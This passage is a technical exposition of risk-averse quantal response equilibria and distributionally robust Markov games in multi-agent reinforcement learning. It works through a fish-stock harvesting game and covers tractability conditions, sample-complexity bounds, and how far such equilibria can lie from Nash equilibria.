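It has three Nash equilibria, in which each player restrains with probability 0, 1/2 or 1.

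A convex risk measure assigns a cost to an uncertain payoff $X$. A better payoff never costs more, adding a sure amount $m$ lowers the cost by $m$, and averaging two payoffs costs no more than the average of their costs. Every such measure has a worst-case form. For a player $i$ facing the policy $\pi_{-i}$, it is

$$\mathrm{Risk}(X)=\max_p\Big\{\mathbb E_p[-X]-\tfrac1\tau D(p,\pi_{-i})\Big\}.$$

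The player imagines an adversary who replaces the others' policy with $p$ but is penalized by $D$ for deviating from the original policy. A larger $\tau$ weakens the penalty and makes the player more cautious. The player considers only the expected payoff in the limit as $\tau$ approaches 0, and only the worst case as $\tau$ goes to infinity. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the maximum has the closed form $\frac1\tau\log\mathbb E[e^{-\tau X}]$.

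Against an opponent who chooses an action by tossing a fair coin, restraining and harvesting both have an expected payoff of 2. With $\tau=1$, however, restraining is worth as much as a sure payoff of 0.68 and harvesting as much as a sure payoff of 1.57, because restraining may yield 0.

A quantal response is a smoothed best response that gives every action some probability and better actions more. The usual logit version makes an action's probability proportional to $e^{\text{payoff}/\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures how error-prone the player is. Equivalently, the player chooses its policy to minimise its cost plus $\eta\,\nu(\pi_i)$, where $\nu$ penalises policies that are too deterministic. Setting $\nu$ to negative entropy gives the logit response, and another choice is the log barrier, $\nu(\pi_i)=-\sum_a\log\pi_i(a)$.

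In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE), each player $i$ minimises $\mathrm{Risk}(X)+\eta_i\nu(\pi_i)$ given the others' policies, where $X$ is player $i$'s payoff averaged over its own random choice of action. The player therefore ignores the risk it creates by randomising. If players also disliked that risk, an equilibrium might not exist.

### A two-by-two example

Let both players use the Kullback–Leibler penalty and the log barrier. A player who restrains with probability $x$ gets $3+x$ if the other restrains and $1-x$ if the other harvests. If the other restrains with probability $y$, the player's cost is

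$$\frac1\tau\log\!\Big(y\,e^{-\tau(3+x)}+(1-y)\,e^{-\tau(1-x)}\Big)-\eta\log x-\eta\log(1-x).$$

Setting the derivative to zero with $x=y$ gives the equilibria:

| $\eta$ | $\tau$ | Probability of restraint in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11, 0.64 or 0.87 |

For two players with these penalties, Mazumdar and colleagues require

$$\eta_1\tau_1\,\eta_2\tau_2\ \ge\ 1.$$

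The first two rows satisfy this condition, and each has a single equilibrium. The third violates it, and the game again has three equilibria, close to the original ones. In the second row, the players make few mistakes but are so cautious that they nearly always harvest.

### Why learning works for any payoffs

The proof turns each player's imagined adversary into a real participant. Player $i$ and its adversary, who chooses $p_i$, have the costs

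$$\begin{aligned}C_i&=-u_i(\pi_i,p_i)-\tfrac1{\tau_i}D(p_i,\pi_j)+\eta_i\nu(\pi_i),\\ \widehat C_i&=\phantom{-}u_i(\pi_i,p_i)+\tfrac1{\tau_i}D(p_i,\pi_j)-\tfrac1{\tau_i}\nu(\pi_j),\end{aligned}$$

where $u_i$ is the original payoff and $j$ is the other player. The adversary can't affect the last term of its cost, so that term doesn't change its behaviour. When the two costs are added, the payoffs cancel. The total over both pairs is

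$$\Big(\eta_1-\tfrac1{\tau_2}\Big)\nu(\pi_1)+\Big(\eta_2-\tfrac1{\tau_1}\Big)\nu(\pi_2).$$

This game has equilibrium collapse, for much the same reason as zero-sum polymatrix games. If the four participants in a CCE each switch to playing their average strategy independently, no deviation can bring a participant's cost below its CCE level, because that cost is concave in the others' strategies. If both coefficients above are non-negative, the total cost is convex, so averaging can't raise it. Each participant's cost therefore stays the same, and none can gain by deviating. Weighting the two pairs differently extends the argument to the condition on the product.

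No-regret learning finds an approximate CCE of the four-participant game, and the players' average strategies then form an approximate RQE. The original payoffs don't appear in the total, so the condition doesn't depend on them.

With more players, the condition becomes $\eta_i\ge\sum_{j\ne i}1/\tau_j$. For ten players with $\tau=1$, $\eta$ must be at least 9. At $\eta=9$, a player who would gain 1 by harvesting would still choose restraint 49% of the time.

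The theorem for several players also assumes that $D$ is jointly convex in the adversary's distribution and the opponents' separate policies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a product policy violates this assumption. If two opponents both play A, or both play B, and the adversary copies them exactly, the penalty is 0. Averaging the two cases gives an adversary's distribution in which the opponents always match, while the actual opponents each choose A or B independently with equal probability. The penalty is then $\log2$, whereas convexity would require it to be 0. A penalty on each opponent's marginal separately satisfies the assumption, but it lets the adversary correlate the opponents without penalty. A player with such a penalty therefore guards against correlation even when $\tau$ is close to 0.

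### Comparison with human play

Mazumdar and colleagues compared RQE with average human play in 13 two-by-two games from published experiments. In one game, the row player chooses between a safe action that pays 200 or 160 and a risky one that pays 370 or 10. For every game, some parameters that satisfy the condition reproduce average play to within 1%.

This shows that the condition doesn't exclude realistic behaviour, but it is weak evidence that people play an RQE, because the model has four free parameters and average play in a two-by-two game consists of only two frequencies. A stronger test would fix the parameters in advance and predict play in new games.

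### Markov games with risk aversion

In a finite-horizon game, the algorithm works backwards, computing a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) of the stage game at each state and step. Players can also be averse to risk in the transitions, through a second penalty on changes to the distribution of the next state.

If the transitions are unknown, the players can first sample each combination of state, step and joint action $N$ times. Mazumdar and colleagues bound the resulting error by

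$$8HL\sqrt{\frac SN\log\frac{2SH\prod_iA_i}{\delta}},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability of failure and $L$ measures how sensitive the transition penalty is to the estimated probabilities. In the later version, *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics* (2025), they acknowledge that the result suffers from the curse of multiagents.

Another test of the method used a small grid with a cliff, where two players move less reliably when they are close together. When player 2 was very cautious, it stayed out of the way and never reached its goal. When it was less cautious, it reached its goal, while player 1 waited in a corner for it to pass.

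RQE can also remove the jump that occurs in the fish-stock game when the continuation value drops below 2, which disrupts value iteration. With $\eta=\tau=1$, the probability of restraint is 0.388 at a continuation value of 2 and 0.390 at 4. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) proves that the backup is a contraction for two players if their objectives satisfy a stronger version of the condition and the discount factor is below a threshold. Q-learning then converges to a stationary RQE, although even a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard to find in the unmodified game. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) develops a policy-based method for infinite-horizon games.

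### Adding linear function approximation

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* extends RQE to large state spaces, so it combines general-sum payoffs, function approximation and a non-additive objective. In its equilibrium, every player's policy minimises the risk-adjusted cost in every state and at every step, given the continuation values. The rewards, transition probabilities and equilibrium action values must all be linear in $d$ known features of the state and the joint action.

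In each episode, the algorithm, RQRE-OVI, works backwards from the last step. It fits each player's action values to past data, adds a bonus for poorly explored features and computes an approximate RQE from the results. Let the regret be the sum, over $K$ episodes, of the largest risk-adjusted gain any player could have made by deviating. With entropy as the regulariser, it is at most of order

$$L\,B\sqrt{d^3H^3K}+KH\cdot(\text{approximation errors}),\qquad B=H(1+\eta\log A),$$

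up to logarithmic factors. Here $L$ measures how strongly errors in the continuation values affect the risk-adjusted backup. The approximation errors come from estimating risk and from solving the stage games inexactly, and more episodes don't reduce them.

If we ignore those errors and constants, reaching an average regret of 1 takes about $5\times10^9$ episodes in a game with 20 features, ten steps, five actions per player and $\eta=L=1$. Because the features describe joint actions, their number $d$ can grow exponentially with the number of players, which would bring back the curse of multiagents.

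The paper treats linear action values as a consequence of linear transitions, but this can fail if players are averse to risk in the transitions. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 0, another leads to a state worth 1, and a third, whose features are the average of the other two, leads to each of these states with probability 0.5. A linear function must give the third action a value of 0.5, but its risk-adjusted value with $\tau=1$ is 0.38. The regression therefore needs an additional completeness assumption, unless players are averse only to the risk their opponents create.

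A second claim is that the equilibrium is unique and changes smoothly with the estimated payoffs, so small fitting errors have small effects. The proof relies on each player's objective being strongly concave in its own policy. Strong concavity doesn't guarantee uniqueness, because the game in the third row of the fish-stock table has this property and three equilibria. The claim also needs a condition on the parameters, like the one that makes the backup a contraction.

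One of the two cooperative tasks in the experiments was a grid version of the stag hunt. Each player gets 4 if both choose stag and 2 if both choose hare. If they choose differently, the one who chose stag gets 0 and the other gets 2. The most risk-averse players settled on hare, with a team return near 20, and the least risk-averse settled on stag, with a return near 60. Cautious players kept more of their return when their partner behaved erratically. This is partly due to the game's rewards, because hare gives 2 whatever the partner does. A team whose return falls from 60 to 20 keeps only a third of it but still matches the return of the cautious team.

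The evidence from Overcooked, where two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen, is more informative because caution barely reduced returns in normal play. When the partner took a fixed, unhelpful action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse players kept 60–80% of their return. Players trained with a Nash solver, or with mistakes but no risk aversion, kept less than 40%. Risk-averse players also earned up to two or three times as much as Nash-trained partners they had never played with. This compares the two members of a pair, so it doesn't show how well they did as a team.

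### Guarding against errors in the transition model

In a distributionally robust Markov game, players are rational and risk-neutral but don't fully trust the transition model. Each player evaluates a policy by its worst expected total reward over an uncertainty set of models. The standard set contains, for each state and joint action, every next-state distribution within total-variation distance $\rho_i$ of the estimated one. This corresponds to an adversary who can change the transitions without penalty up to that distance.

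This kind of caution doesn't make Nash equilibria easier to find. The players may fear different errors, so a zero-sum game stops being zero-sum. If player 1 wins a prize of 1 from player 2 with an estimated probability of 0.5, and both allow for an error of 0.1 in that estimate, player 1 values the game at 0.4 and player 2 at $-0.6$. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) cites a proof that robust Nash equilibria are PPAD-hard to find even in two-player zero-sum games with uncertain rewards. Most work on learning therefore aims for a robust CCE.

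Learning one is harder than learning an ordinary CCE because the worst case is not linear in the transition probabilities. In Wang's example, two states have values 0 and 1, two equally likely joint actions lead to one state each, and $\rho=\tfrac12$. The worst-case values of the two joint actions are 0 and $\tfrac12$, which average $\tfrac14$. But averaging the transitions first gives each state probability $\tfrac12$, and the adversary can then move all the probability to the state with value 0, so the worst-case value is 0. V-learning's updates need an unbiased estimate from a single observed next state, and no such estimate exists here.

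Wang's algorithm instead draws a batch of $n$ next states for the joint action the players chose. Every player computes its own worst case from the same batch and passes the result to its bandit algorithm. The average error of this estimate is at most the range of the continuation values divided by $2\sqrt n$, however many states there are. Working backwards, the algorithm finds a robust $\varepsilon$-CCE from about

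$$\frac{S\,A\,H^5D^4}{\varepsilon^4},\qquad D=\max_i\min\{H,1/\rho_i\},$$

samples, where $A$ is the largest number of actions of any player. The best earlier bound for this uncertainty set was $SH^3D\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 states, ten steps, ten players with five actions each, $\rho_i=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the new bound is about $3\times10^{10}$ and the old one $5\times10^{12}$. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ the old bound is smaller again, because the new one grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Both algorithms need a simulator.

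Earlier work avoided the curse of multiagents by changing the uncertainty set. One version averages the transitions over the other players' actions before taking the worst case, which gives 0 instead of $\tfrac14$ in Wang's example. In May 2026, Gai and Shi combined this version with separate linear features for each player. With a simulator, their algorithm needs about $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples, regardless of the number of states. For ten steps, 20 features and $\varepsilon=1$, this is $8\times10^{12}$ samples, so the method is useful mainly when there are too many states to list. Without a simulator, the regret over $T$ episodes is of order $dAH^2\sqrt T$, but the players must be able to practise in altered environments from the uncertainty set.

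If players care about their average reward per step over an unlimited run, a stationary robust Nash equilibrium may not exist. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026) proves this using a zero-sum game with three states and two actions. A tiny change in a player's policy can let the adversary trap the game in a different group of states, so the long-run average jumps. This problem doesn't arise with discounting, because distant steps matter little.

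Roch and Wang prove that an equilibrium exists if play can get from every state to every other under all deterministic policies and all models in the uncertainty set. The result extends to a weaker condition that allows several groups of states in which play can stay forever. Equilibria of discounted games with $\gamma$ close to 1 then approximate equilibria of the average-reward games. One of their two algorithms must solve for a Nash equilibrium in every stage game. The other avoids this but is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point.

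### How far an RQE can be from a Nash equilibrium

One objection to RQE is that it solves a different game from the original. Suppose player 1 can take a sure payoff of 1 or gamble, getting 100 if player 2 plays A and 0 if player 2 plays B. Player 2 gets 1 for A and 0 for B. In the only Nash equilibrium, player 1 gambles, player 2 plays A, and player 1 gets 100. In the RQE with $\eta=\tau=1$, player 2 plays A 62% of the time and player 1 gambles 38% of the time, so player 1's expected payoff is 24. Player 1 could expect 62 by always gambling against the same strategy. Raising the payoff of 100 can make the gap between these two expected payoffs arbitrarily large.

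A general bound is easy to derive. With the log barrier and the Kullback–Leibler penalty, mistakes cost a player at most $\eta(A-1)$ in its risk-adjusted payoff, and risk aversion changes the value of a policy by at most $\tau R^2/8$, where $R$ is the range of its payoffs. An RQE is therefore an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the original one-shot game with

$$\varepsilon=\eta(A-1)+\frac{\tau R^2}8.$$

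If both players have the same parameters, the tractability condition requires $\eta\tau\ge1$, which makes this bound at least $R\sqrt{(A-1)/2}$. This minimum is 71% of the payoff range with two actions and the whole range with three, so the bound guarantees little or nothing.

Rescaling the payoffs doesn't lead the players to a Nash equilibrium. Multiplying all the payoffs by 100 has the same effect as dividing $\eta$ by 100 and multiplying $\tau$ by 100, which leaves $\eta\tau$ unchanged. The players make fewer mistakes but become more cautious, and they approach the policies with the best worst case instead. Unless P = PPAD, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

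The distance may still be small in some games. In the fish-stock stage game with $\eta=\tau=1$, a player can gain only 0.09 by deviating. For a known game, one can compute this gain and decide whether the policy is good enough. But a small gain from deviating doesn't imply a good outcome. Restraining 39% of the time gives each player about 1.5 in the discounted game, compared with 4 for permanent restraint.

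The objection matters less if the players really are cautious and error-prone, because the modified game is then the one they are playing. It matters more for a designer who chooses $\eta$ and $\tau$ to make the computation easy. What the designer gets in return is protection against partners who don't behave as expected. By the worst-case form, a player whose opponent switches from $\pi_{-i}$ to any other policy $p$ gets at least

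$$-\mathrm{Risk}(X)-\tfrac1\tau D(p,\pi_{-i}).$$

In the fish-stock stage game with $\eta=\tau=1$, this guarantees a player at least 0.57 if the other always harvests, and the player actually gets 0.61. A player who always restrains, as in the best Nash equilibrium, would get 0 against the same opponent.
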